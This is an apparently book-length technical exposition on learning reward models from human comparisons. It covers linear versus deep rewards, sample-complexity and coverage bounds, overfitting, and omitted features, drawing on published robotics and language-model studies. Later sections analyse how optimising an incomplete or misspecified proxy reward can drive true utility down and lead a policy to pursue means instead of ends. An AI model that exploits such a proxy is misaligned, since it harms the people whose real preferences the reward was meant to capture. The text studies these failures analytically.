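Suppose a person scores designs directly, with random errors of variance 1, and scores each of the 512 possible designs equally often. If a least-squares model has k terms, noise in n scores adds an average squared error of k/n to its rewards. Suppose also that interactions between pairs contribute 0.1 to the variance of the true reward, and that there are no larger interactions. The total squared errors are then:

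| Scores collected | Single effects only (9 terms) | Singles and pairs (45 terms) | All 511 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.998 |
| 2,560 | 0.104 | 0.018 | 0.200 |
| 5,120 | 0.102 | 0.009 | 0.100 |
| 51,200 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

The linear model beats the full one until there are about 5,000 scores. The full model's 502 extra terms add an error of 502 divided by the number of scores, which falls to 0.1 at 5,020 scores. That equals the linear model's error from leaving out interactions, which more data cannot reduce. If the interactions contributed only 0.01, the linear model would stay ahead until about 50,000 scores. The model with pairs does best throughout the table because it has enough capacity for the task and little more.

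The models rank differently in Binaryworld, where the reward depends on whether exactly four or five of nine cells are blue. The linear fit leaves 0.465 of the total variance of 0.492 unexplained, so with the same noise the full model would overtake it at about 1,080 scores. Adding pairs would explain no more of the variance and would increase the estimation error.

A deep network can represent all 511 terms without having to estimate each one separately. If a few hidden units capture the rule, as four do in Binaryworld, the network may need far less data than the number of terms suggests.

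Luo and colleagues tested the trade-off by training networks of many sizes on 16,384 synthetic comparisons. The true reward was a sine function of ten transformed inputs. The networks had between 3 and 13 layers, each 4 to 4,096 units wide, and the team repeated every configuration 50 times. They measured regret, the true reward lost by choosing the action the network scores highest. As the networks grew, regret fell and then rose. However, a broad range of sizes came close to the best result, so a developer doesn't need to find the ideal capacity exactly.

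Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, bound the reward a policy loses when a linear reward model has to approximate a nonlinear reward. If the closest linear reward is within ε of the true reward everywhere, the bound includes a term proportional to √(d/n), for d features and n comparisons, plus a constant 2ε. More comparisons shrink the first term but not the constant, which is 2ε because the model can score the chosen action ε too high and the best action ε too low.

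In the tower example, a tower adds 2 to the reward at low friction and subtracts 2 at high friction. The closest linear reward, even with a constant added, is off by 1 for every design, so the bound allows a permanent loss of 2. A policy that always builds the tower loses exactly that much whenever friction is high.

### How many comparisons a linear reward needs

When the true reward is linear, the estimation error has a simple bound. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, considered a person who compares two responses to the same prompt and answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. Let xᵢ be the difference between the two responses' features in comparison i, w* the true weights and ŵ the weights that fit the data best. With probability at least 1 − δ,

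$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat w-w^*)\cdot x_i\big)^2 \;\le\; C\,\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}$$

where C is a constant. The left side is the average squared error in the predicted reward differences. The number γ gets smaller as the possible rewards get larger, because people's answers to lopsided comparisons are nearly certain and so reveal little about the size of the difference.

Doubling the number of comparisons halves the bound. With δ at 5% and γ unchanged, going from 9 features to all 511 terms multiplies the bound by (511 + 3)/(9 + 3), or about 43. A designer who adds every possible product to a linear model therefore needs many more comparisons to get the same bound, although the model remains easy to fit.

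This bound covers only comparisons like those in the data, and a trained policy may do something else. Zhu and colleagues therefore give a second bound, on the reward the policy loses:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}\;\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar\phi^{*}-v)\big\|$$

Here Σ is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the comparisons, φ̄* is the average feature vector of the best policy's responses, and v is a reference point, such as the most common feature vector in the data. The last factor measures coverage and is small if many comparisons vary the features that distinguish the best policy from the reference point. It grows without limit as the share of such comparisons falls to zero.

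The second bound applies to pessimistic maximum likelihood, a cautious method that uses every set of weights that fits the data reasonably well and selects the policy with the best worst case across them. Maximising the best-fitting reward has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which this simpler method loses at least 0.1 on average at every sample size, while the cautious method's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They also show that no method can improve on the second bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For language models, they see the usual penalty on drifting from the starting model as a rough substitute for this caution, because it keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover.

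### Combinations that the data never contain

The tower example shows why coverage matters for interactions. If every tower in the data stands on low-friction blocks, the product tf, which is 1 only for a tower at high friction, is zero in every design. Its weight then has no effect on any prediction on this data, so all values of the weight fit equally well. Adding more comparisons of the same kind would not change that.

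Even without evidence about towers at high friction, every model predicts a reward for them. A linear reward without the product term gives a tower the same value as at low friction. A deep network's prediction depends on its architecture, its starting weights and how training happened to extend the pattern in the data.

A few examples of a case give only a rough estimate of its weight. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 comparisons test a tower at high friction and the rest test one at low friction. If the two cases have separate weights, which is equivalent to including the product, the coverage factor for the high-friction case is 1/√0.001, or about 32. The estimate for that case is only as precise as one from ten comparisons. If each answer has an 88% chance of being the expected one, there is also a 28% chance that all ten agree. If they do, making the weight more extreme always improves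 the fit.

Learning an interaction among more features requires examples of rarer combinations. Among 1,000 random designs with nine yes-or-no features, about 72 of the 512 possible patterns will be missing on average. In real data, features tend to occur together, which leaves more patterns missing. For example, skilled builders put towers almost only under slippery blocks, so recordings of their work would contain almost no towers at high friction.

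### Bounds for more general rewards

The number of features is not a suitable measure of complexity for models other than weighted sums. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) uses a bracketing number instead. A bracket is a pair of functions, one slightly above the other, and the bracketing number is how many brackets it takes to enclose every set of predictions the model class can make. The logarithm of this number replaces d, the number of features, and for linear rewards it is roughly proportional to d.

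The reason for the logarithm is easiest to see in a class with finitely many functions. If each weight can take one of ten values, there are 10⁹ linear rewards on nine features and 10⁵¹¹ rewards on all the terms. The natural logarithms of these numbers are about 21 and 1,177, so the second class is about 57 times as complex, which matches the ratio of the number of weights, 511 to 9.

Zhan and colleagues prove that a cautious method can match any target policy that the data cover, with a number of comparisons that grows only polynomially. They measure coverage by comparing each candidate reward's error on the target policy with its error on the data, then taking the worst candidate in the class. A more flexible class has more candidates that agree on the data but differ elsewhere, so coverage by this measure can only stay the same or get worse. Extra capacity can therefore require wider coverage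 as well as more comparisons. The exact method is also computationally hard in general, so developers would have to approximate it in practice.

For a nonlinear reward with finitely many parameters, Zhu and colleagues could only prove an error bound with a term that does not vanish as the data grow. This term depends on how strongly the reward curves as its parameters change, and it is zero for a linear reward. The error is the distance between the fitted and true parameters, which is a demanding standard for a neural network. For example, swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the rewards, so no comparison can detect the swap.

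Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring error in the rewards themselves. If the true reward has d inputs and smoothness β, roughly the number of times it can be differentiated, their bound on the squared error shrinks as

$$N^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. With ten inputs and β = 1, the exponent is −1/12, so halving the bound takes 2¹² = 4,096 times as many comparisons. With β = 10 it takes only eight times as many, and for a linear reward it takes twice as many. A flexible network can learn from a manageable amount of data if the reward is smooth or has few inputs, but a rough function of many inputs may need an impossible amount.

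These worst-case formulas are a poor guide to choosing a network's size. For ten inputs, β = 1 and 16,384 comparisons, they give a width of 45,600 units and a depth of about 43,000 layers. The largest networks in the team's experiments had 13 layers of 4,096 units, and they were already larger than the size that performed best.

The clarity of people's preferences also matters, because a policy can choose the best action even if the rewards are slightly wrong. If people often see little difference between the best action and another, the bound on lost reward is proportional to the cube root of the squared error. If the best action nearly always wins by a clear margin, the bound is close to proportional to the squared error. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1 in the first case and about 0.001 in the second. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues replaced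 between 10% and 80% of the comparisons with near coin tosses, and regret rose with the proportion replaced.

### Gains grow slowly with more comparisons

In practice, developers want to know how much better a policy becomes when they collect more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit that depends on two quantities. M is the number of comparisons, and K is the divergence budget, which limits how far the policy's output probabilities may move from those of the starting model. The attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

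$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The model treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The policy picks one of the admissible answers, which make up a fraction p of all answers for a given prompt.

The K term arises because choosing answers more selectively moves the policy further from its starting point. The best of N random answers is on average about σ√(2 ln N) better than a typical one. Always choosing it produces a divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N from the starting policy, which is close to ln N for large N. The gain at divergence K is therefore about σ√(2K).

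The log M term comes from the number of answers in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and since the rewards are independent, the estimated reward of every other answer is just the average. On average, about 2pM of the answers in the data suit a given prompt, and choosing the best of them gains at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). Comparing every pair in a group of about √(2M) answers comes within a factor of √2 of this limit when M is large. Random errors in the comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry formula don't change the form of the law.

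When data are the limit, squaring M doubles its logarithm and so multiplies the gain by √2. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million increases the gain by about 41%, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds about 5%. The useful divergence budget, K, grows with log M, so the increase to a million comparisons would only justify doubling it. The policy misses part of the possible gain if the budget is too small, and is exposed to errors in the reward if it is too large.

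The upper limit applies to any method of fitting the reward, so in this model extra capacity can't make up for missing comparisons. But the model assumes that rewards are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise from one answer to others with similar features, and a good one might do so better than a poor one.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of a person. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and split each set into 300 pairs. They then fitted reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. On 128 new prompts, each fitted model chose the best of up to 8,192 answers, and the team recorded the highest true reward it reached for any number of answers.

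For the smallest reward model with noiseless comparisons, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These fits clearly favour logarithmic growth, but they don't establish whether this model's gain follows √log M or log M. When Bradley–Terry noise flipped about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest model slightly better. Tests favoured √log M for the two larger models with noiseless comparisons.

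The fits leave two constants free, so they test the shape of the law but not its predicted size. The team increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest data set covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the wider range of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

### Linear and deep rewards with 110 million routes

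Google Maps provides a test with far more data than most reward-learning projects have. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes rewards learned from 110 million routes that people had travelled, on a road network with about 200 million states. The researchers compared three kinds of reward:

- a weighted sum of road features such as travel time, distance, surface and road type
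- a dense neural network on these features, with two hidden layers of 18 units
- a per-segment reward, which has one adjustable number for every road segment, with a penalty that pushes unneeded numbers to zero

They trained separate versions for different regions and tested them in nine cities. Each percentage below is the share of held-out journeys for which the highest-reward route exactly matched the traveller's, with the reward model trained by the best algorithm. The parameter counts are for the worldwide model.

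| Reward | Parameters | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Dense network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Per-segment | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Dense network plus per-segment | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

For cars, replacing the linear reward with the dense network raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, while the per-segment reward raised it by 3.7. With 360,000 test routes, even the smaller gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but it depended on the training method. Under an older algorithm based on *Learning to Search*, the dense network was no better than the linear reward for cars, and adding it to the per-segment reward lowered accuracy.

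The per-segment reward is linear because it is a weighted sum in which each segment is a feature. It did better because it captured facts that the other features missed. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. The per-segment model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which cancelled the mistake. A dense network using the same road features could not have distinguished this gate from a real barrier.

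Learning this many parameters is feasible only because there is so much data. An average car journey covers about 100 segments, so if all 110 million routes were car journeys, each segment would be travelled about 30 times on average. Quiet roads are travelled far less, and the parameters learned for one road don't transfer to any other. The per-segment reward also gave people's actual routes much lower probabilities than the linear reward did, even though its top choice was right more often. Combining it with the dense network fixed the low probabilities.

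Travellers' preferences may contain more interactions than the dense network's small benefit suggests. Each regional network was tiny, and all the models started from the hand-tuned baseline. A larger network, or one with inputs such as the time of day, might have found more of these interactions.

### What a network learns first

A model with enough data and capacity can still learn too little if training stops too soon. Kalimeris and colleagues found in 2019 that networks trained by gradient descent tend to first fit the part of a function that a linear model could capture, then fit more complicated parts later.

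A single rectified linear unit that adds up nine features, each coded as +1 or −1, illustrates why. If all 512 patterns are equally common, the average product of the unit's output with one feature is 0.5. With a product of two features the average is 0.14, with a product of eight it is 0.02 in magnitude, and with the product of all nine it is exactly zero. Near the start of training, these averages determine how strongly each effect in the reward changes the unit's output weight. A single feature's effect therefore changes the weight almost four times as much as a two-feature interaction of the same size, and about 25 times as much as an eight-feature one. A real network has many units with unequal weights, and some of them respond to the nine-feature product, but usually only weakly.

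Barak and colleagues studied the extreme case in 2022, training networks on functions that are only a product of several features. The loss barely moved for a long time and then dropped suddenly. The weights were changing slowly throughout, so a flat loss curve doesn't prove that the network has stopped learning.

A deep reward model stopped early in training may therefore behave like a linear one with added noise. In Binaryworld, such a network may have learned only that fewer blue cells are slightly better. The bridge-building CNN had a small training budget, and the near-linear part of what it learned would have been a weighted sum over the picture, which is a poor predictor of whether a bridge stands.

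A developer can check whether a deep reward model has learned interactions between features by fitting a linear model to its scores on a varied set of inputs. If the linear model reproduces nearly all the variation in those scores, the network is making little use of interactions so far. Training it for longer, and then on more data, would show whether training length or data was the limit. Language reward models start with features from pretraining, so they may need much less training time to learn interactions that those features already capture.

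### Too many passes through the data

Training for too long causes the opposite problem, because the network starts to fit chance patterns in the answers. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues, who trained the language model InstructGPT, noted that a reward model's loss on new comparisons can rise after a single epoch (one pass through the training data). Developers of language reward models therefore often train for only one epoch. Aouad and colleagues did so in 2026 for every data set, including the one with 300,000 comparisons.

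*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) traces the problem to options that appear in very few comparisons. In its example, option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have rewards of 0. People compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. About 73% of the thousand answers favour option 1, so the fitted reward gap between options 1 and 2 settles close to 1.

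Option 3 appears in only one comparison, so no opposing answer can balance the result. The person picks option 3 with probability 0.27. If they do, the loss keeps falling as the score of option 3 rises towards infinity, and a policy that maximises this reward will choose option 3 and earn nothing. If the person picks option 1 instead, the score of option 3 falls towards minus infinity, which is also wrong but does less damage.

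Stopping early prevents this. After one step of gradient descent from equal scores, each option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. That difference is about +460 for option 1, about −460 for option 2, and either +1 or −1 for option 3, so option 1 ranks first whichever way option 3's single comparison went. The scores are still inaccurate, because options 2 and 3 have equal true rewards but get very different scores.

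Iterative data smoothing lets training continue by changing the labels as well as the model. After each epoch, it replaces every label with a weighted average of the old label and the model's current prediction. If the label is 1 and the prediction is 0.6 with a weight of 0.7, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The model learns the right probability for pairs with many comparisons before their labels change much, but for rare pairs the labels drift towards 0.5 first, and the scores stay close together.

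The method still requires stopping training at the right time. According to the paper's analysis of a pair of options, the labels and rewards both stop changing only when the options have equal rewards and every label is 0.5. The step sizes must let the model reach a good fit long before it drifts to that state.

Zhu and colleagues tested smoothing on pairs of chatbot answers, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model to supply the preferences. They trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With ordinary training, the loss on new comparisons began to rise after one or two epochs, but with smoothing it fell and then levelled off. They then trained policies on the best version of each reward model. The true reward began falling within a few thousand steps under the ordinary reward but kept rising under the smoothed one. The team also returned to the best checkpoint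 after each epoch, which would help keep the loss from rising even without smoothing. They acknowledge that bias in the data, as well as chance variation, may contribute to these failures.

Stopping reward model training at the lowest loss on held-out comparisons may not produce the best policy, since intermediate checkpoints of a judge model can train better policies. The one-epoch rule also conflicts with the long training that interactions need. If repeating the data causes overfitting, a developer can train for longer only by collecting more comparisons. This limit most affects a network that has to learn a high-order interaction from scratch.

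### When the policy keeps changing the data

If each new policy generates the behaviour for the next round of comparisons, the data cover what the policy does now but can lose the evidence for what it learned earlier. Once a robot always builds towers at low friction and never at high friction, the two designs in each comparison will either both have a tower or both lack one, so new comparisons contain no information about the tower's value. If the developer refits the reward only on recent data, the value it assigns to the tower can drift until the policy starts making mistakes again.

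In El Amrani's bridge experiments, for example, each comparison dropped out of the data after five rounds. Keeping all the data avoids this loss but trains the reward model unevenly. If the model carries its weights over and makes one pass per round, then after 20 rounds it has trained on the first comparisons 20 times and the latest ones once. It may have overfitted the oldest answers, which describe behaviour the policy no longer produces, while it has barely begun to learn from the newest. Training the reward model afresh each round evens out the number of passes but takes more computing.

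The shifting data also affect a linear reward that lacks a needed interaction. Its weight on the tower changes sign whenever the more common case switches between low and high friction, so the reward can look adequate in each round but never settle. With enough data on both cases, a model that includes the interaction would learn the same reward in every round.

Choosing comparisons deliberately can help. The 2023 analysis by Zhu and colleagues suggests asking about the pair whose feature difference is least covered by the existing data. For a linear reward, the matrix Σ identifies such pairs directly. The method would therefore select a comparison involving a tower at high friction if the features included the product tf. Without the product, it would miss that case, as Shi and Knox's method does. A deep network has no equally exact measure of coverage, so developers have to approximate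 one, for example by measuring how much the predictions of several networks differ.

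## When the model omits something the person values

More comparisons and longer training reduce estimation error, but they don't let a reward model respond to something it can't represent. This may be a property missing from its input, an interaction between features that it can't compute, or an earlier event that it has no record of.

A deeper network can learn a missing interaction between two features if both are in its input and the data cover their combinations, but it can't learn a property that the input omits. Suppose a person wants a robot arm to keep its distance from people, but the input lists only the arm's joints and the objects on the table. Two clips can then have identical inputs even though the arm nearly hits someone in one of them. Any network given that input, however deep, will score both clips the same.

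The same problem arises when the reward depends on past events that the input doesn't record, as when a second inspection of a wall is worthless. In some tasks, the preferences themselves change over time. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, treats such non-stationary rewards as a separate problem and explicitly models how the reward changes.

Sometimes a property is missing from the list of features but present in the raw input. For example, a camera image shows where people are standing, even if nobody has defined a feature for the distance to them. A network trained on the image could learn that feature from enough data, but a weighted sum of the hand-made features could not.

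### What an omission does to the other weights

Leaving out one feature also distorts the weights on the features that remain. Suppose an arm carries an open cup of coffee, and the true reward is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the arm's speed and x₂ is the amount it spills. If the model contains only x₁, least squares gives speed the weight

$$\hat w_1 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_1)} = w_1 + w_2\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, x_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_1)}$$

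The last ratio is how much more the arm spills, on average, for each extra unit of speed. If w₁ = 1, w₂ = −3 and the ratio is 0.5, the fitted weight is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the model penalises speed even though the person likes it.

More data would only bring the estimate closer to −0.5. The weight is useful as long as the cups are open, because faster movements are then worse on balance. It is wrong for a cup with a lid, because the arm will move slowly for no reason. If the training cups had lids, the ratio would be 0 and the fitted weight 1, and the arm would carry open cups at full speed.

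A deep network with the same input has the same problem. The best prediction from speed alone is w₁x₁ + w₂E[x₂ | x₁], where E[x₂ | x₁] is the average spillage at that speed. If coffee spills only above a certain speed, a deep network can learn that threshold, unlike a linear model, but neither can separate the person's liking for speed from their dislike of spills.

When the model contains several features, each one's weight shifts by w₂ times its coefficient in a regression that predicts the omitted feature from the included ones. Even a feature that the person doesn't care about can therefore get a large weight. The same formula applies to a missing interaction, with the product in place of x₂. This is why the tower's weight depended on the share of comparisons at high friction.

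When a reward model is learned from comparisons, omitting a feature weakens the weights on the other features, even if it is uncorrelated with them. Suppose a person's true weights are 1 for speed and −3 for spilling. One clip in each pair is faster by one unit, and it spills one unit more or one unit less with equal chance. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person prefers the faster clip 98% of the time when it spills less and 12% of the time when it spills more, which averages 55%. A model that contains only speed therefore learns a weight of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, instead of 1.

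An omission can also cause the model to reward a means as if it were an end. Suppose each block used in a bridge reduces the true reward by 1 and a standing bridge adds 10, but the model's only feature is the number of blocks. If each extra block raises the chance of standing by 0.3 in the training data, the fitted weight on blocks is −1 + 10 × 0.3 = 2, so the robot is rewarded for using up blocks. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small error of this kind can have severe consequences. In its example, the true goal gives a large reward M, but reaching it also means a very long stay in an ordinary state. If the learned reward wrongly gives M/20 for being at an intermediate step, the policy with the highest average learned reward stays at that step and never pursues the goal.

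### Mini-golf with two features

In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) used human evaluators to measure how much is lost when a reward model leaves out a nonlinearity. Ten people taught a robot a variant of mini-golf with eight targets, and each person had given each target a different score from 2 to 9. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, and these were also the only two features of the reward. It had no information about the scores or the targets' locations.

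A weighted sum of speed and angle is always highest at a corner of the range. If the weight on speed is positive, the fastest shot is best, and if it is negative, the slowest is. The same goes for the angle. The robot therefore can't aim at a target near the middle, whatever weights it learns.

Each person answered 15 comparisons for each of three methods, plus five random ones that served as a test. Two of the methods chose their questions actively, selecting pairs whose answers the model could not predict with confidence but which, by its estimate, the person could answer with confidence. The robot then played the best shot according to each learned reward, and the person rated each shot from 1 to 9.

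| Reward model | Questions | Test accuracy | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Chosen actively | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Linear | Chosen actively | 0.62 | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 0.62 | 5.1 |

The accuracies of 0.74 and 0.62 correspond to 37 and 31 correct predictions, from only 50 test answers in all. The difference was statistically significant, but the ratings are stronger evidence because people were rating the behaviour that each reward produced. The linear model and the Gaussian process with random questions predicted equally well, yet the linear model's shots got lower ratings. The linear model did well only occasionally, when a person's favourite target was near the edge. The accuracy of 0.62 with random questions suggests that 15 comparisons are too few for a flexible model unless they are well chosen.

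If the features also included the squares and the product of speed and angle, a linear reward could have a single peak anywhere in the range. That would be enough to hit the favourite target, though not to rank all eight. Bıyık and colleagues did not try this, so their study doesn't show that the task needed a Gaussian process. In their simulations of driving and throwing, the Gaussian process did better when the true reward was quadratic. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up.

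### When optimising an incomplete reward does harm

An incomplete reward may still be useful if optimising it improves some of what the person wants. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when optimising such a reward must eventually make the person worse off. In their model, a state of the world has L attributes, and the person's utility rises with every one of them. A constraint limits how high the attributes can all be at once. The robot maximises a proxy function that omits at least one attribute and rises with each of the others.

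If the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher. The argument applies to any proxy whose score rises with each included attribute, whether it is a weighted sum or a deep network.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The person's utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose those two start at 2 each and always stay equal to each other, as do the two omitted attributes:

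| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 6.78 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.50 | 2.78 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises at first and ends below where it started.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Suppose two attributes x and y can add up to at most zero, and the person's utility is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ. At x = y = 0 the utility is −2. A robot that maximises x alone can move to x = 3 and y = −3, where the utility is about −20, and then to x = 10 and y = −10, where it is about −22,000. The utility falls faster and faster because each further unit of x adds less utility than the last, while each further unit of y lost removes more.

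This result depends on several assumptions, which hold in some tasks and not in others:

- **Diminishing returns.** The theorem requires that moving far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad for the person. If utility were 2x + y under the same limit, maximising x would keep helping forever. With x + 2y it would keep hurting. A linear utility can therefore go either way, depending on whether the proxy includes what the person values most.
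- **More is always better.** Utility has to rise with every attribute, which excludes preferences such as a medium speed or a tower only at low friction. A designer can often redefine the attribute, for example as closeness to the ideal speed, but that attribute then has a maximum. Omitted-feature bias can also give the proxy a negative weight on something the person likes, a case that the theorem doesn't cover.
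- **A shared constraint.** Every attribute competes for the same resources. This is plausible for space on a screen or a person's attention. It fails when improving the proxy also improves what it omits, as when a more stable bridge is also safer to stand under.
- **No floor on the damage.** An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the recommendation example, pushing diversity below zero would free no resources, because its square would grow again. The loss therefore stops at a utility of 14.1.
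- **Complete optimisation.** The robot has to push the proxy as far as it can go. Stopping at 5 in the example would give the best possible outcome, but the theorem gives no general rule for when to stop.
- **A fixed proxy.** Nobody corrects the reward along the way. Developers who collect new comparisons during training don't satisfy this assumption, although new comparisons help only if the model can represent what people now object to.

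*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) has no experiments, so it doesn't show how often real tasks meet these conditions. One reviewer observed in the reviews published by NeurIPS that the paper's result depends largely on its assumptions of steady increase.

In one of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse, the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant. A suitable proxy then matches true utility exactly, so any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. But another reviewer pointed out that a robot following this rule would have to keep cutting a growing tree to hold its height constant.

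The second remedy is to update the proxy repeatedly so that it contains the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. In the example, these are always the smallest attributes, so the updates would move the system towards 5 for each. This works only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person updates the proxy. The same reviewer objected that choosing these attributes requires the true utility function, which the person could then give to the robot. This objection is too strong, since people can often name what worries them most at the moment without being able to write down everything they value, although they can only name things they have noticed.

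### Recognising that no available reward fits

A robot that learns from people usually works out which of its possible rewards best explains their behaviour. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) added a check on whether any of them explains it well. In the paper's example, a woman pushes a robot arm away from her body, but the robot's features don't include distance to people. The push also happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so an ordinary learner infers that she wants it lower.

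Their method compares the person's actual push with the easiest push that would have had the same effect on the known features:

1. Work out how the push changes the planned path, and how that changes each known feature.
2. Find the smallest push u* that would have produced the same feature changes.
3. Compare it with the actual push u by computing β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)), where k is the number of directions in which the person can push.
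4. Convert β̂ into a probability that the correction concerned a known feature, using earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew.
5. Update the weights in full if that probability is 1, not at all if it is 0, and partially in between.

For example, suppose a person can push a robot arm in two directions, sideways and vertically, and the robot's model includes only the arm's height above the table. If the person pushes with a force of 5 sideways and 1 down, a push of 1 straight down would have lowered the arm just as much. So β̂ = 2/(2(26 − 1)) = 0.04, and the person was probably correcting something other than height. If they push 0.5 sideways and 1 down, β̂ = 2/(2(1.25 − 1)) = 4, which is consistent with correcting the height.

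In the first study, 12 people corrected a robot arm that did not learn from the corrections. The values of β̂ were significantly higher when the robot knew the feature the person was correcting. In a second study, 12 participants corrected a learning robot in four tasks, two of which involved a feature it lacked. The method brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to the desired path than ordinary learning did in those two tasks, and made no significant difference in the others. Participants also reported having to undo fewer unwanted changes with the method.

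The method requires nothing extra from the person during the task, but it only prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing. The woman's robot arm still doesn't keep its distance, so she has to push it again next time. The method can also miss an omitted feature that closely resembles a known one. If someone pushes the arm straight down to protect a shelf above it, the push is also an efficient way to lower the arm, so the robot will wrongly learn that the person likes it near the table.

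### Teaching the missing feature

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), the robot asks the person to teach the missing feature with traces when β̂ falls below a threshold. To teach "close to the laptop", for instance, the person places the arm directly above the laptop and guides it outwards until it is far enough away. The feature's value should fall steadily along the trace, so the person never has to assign it a number.

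A trace of 31 states, the average length in the main experiments, provides 31 × 30/2 = 465 comparisons, because the earlier state in each pair should have the higher feature value. A small network learns the feature from these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to feature values instead of returns. Further terms in the loss push the feature toward the same high value at the start of every trace and the same low value at the end. The robot then adds the feature to its linear reward with an initial weight of zero and uses the original correction to adjust that weight.

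An expert could teach simple features, such as height above the table, with four traces. A feature for passing between two objects needed more traces, and the network learned only its general shape. Twelve novices taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. Their features were much closer in quality to the expert's than to an untrained network's. All the novices had technical backgrounds, and several found it frustrating to move the arm with a mouse.

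The team compared this approach with a deep network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. When one of three features was missing, the taught feature led to a more accurate reward than the deep network learned at every amount of data, up to ten traces or demonstrations. This held even when novices taught the features and the deep network learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real robot.

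When the robot had to learn every feature from scratch, expert-taught features still helped with rewards that combined two or three features. Features taught by novices gave no reliable advantage, perhaps because errors add up when a reward combines several noisy features. The comparison with the deep network also used only small data sets, and more demonstrations might have closed the gap.

Feature teaching requires the person to know which feature is missing and to demonstrate it from high to low values. Bobu and colleagues note that this would be hard for something as abstract as comfort, and cumbersome for a strict limit. The participants taught features that the researchers had described to them, so the study doesn't show whether people can identify a missing feature themselves. The robot's input must also contain the relevant raw information. Without the laptop's position, for example,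 no number of traces could teach the robot to measure its distance to the laptop.

### Adding a learned feature to hand-made ones

A network can learn a missing feature from a person's comparisons, so the person doesn't have to name it. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) started with four hand-made features for a simulated car: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. They added a fifth, computed by a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, and fitted it together with the reward weights.

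Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 comparisons, of which 70 trained the network and 30 helped choose among 40 training runs. On 75 further comparisons, the extra feature improved accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2% and 21%. The exception was the driver whom the hand-made features already predicted best. Nearly all the drivers' learned rewards led to almost the same route when they used only the hand-made features, but the routes differed from driver to driver when the extra feature was included.

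The input still limited what the network could learn. The network received the distance between the two cars but not which one was in front, so the reward it learned for one driver was just as high behind the other car as ahead of it. After the team added an input for whether the gap was growing or shrinking, the network learned that this driver preferred to be in front. More layers could not have produced this result from the original four inputs. The extra input did not have the same effect for every driver.

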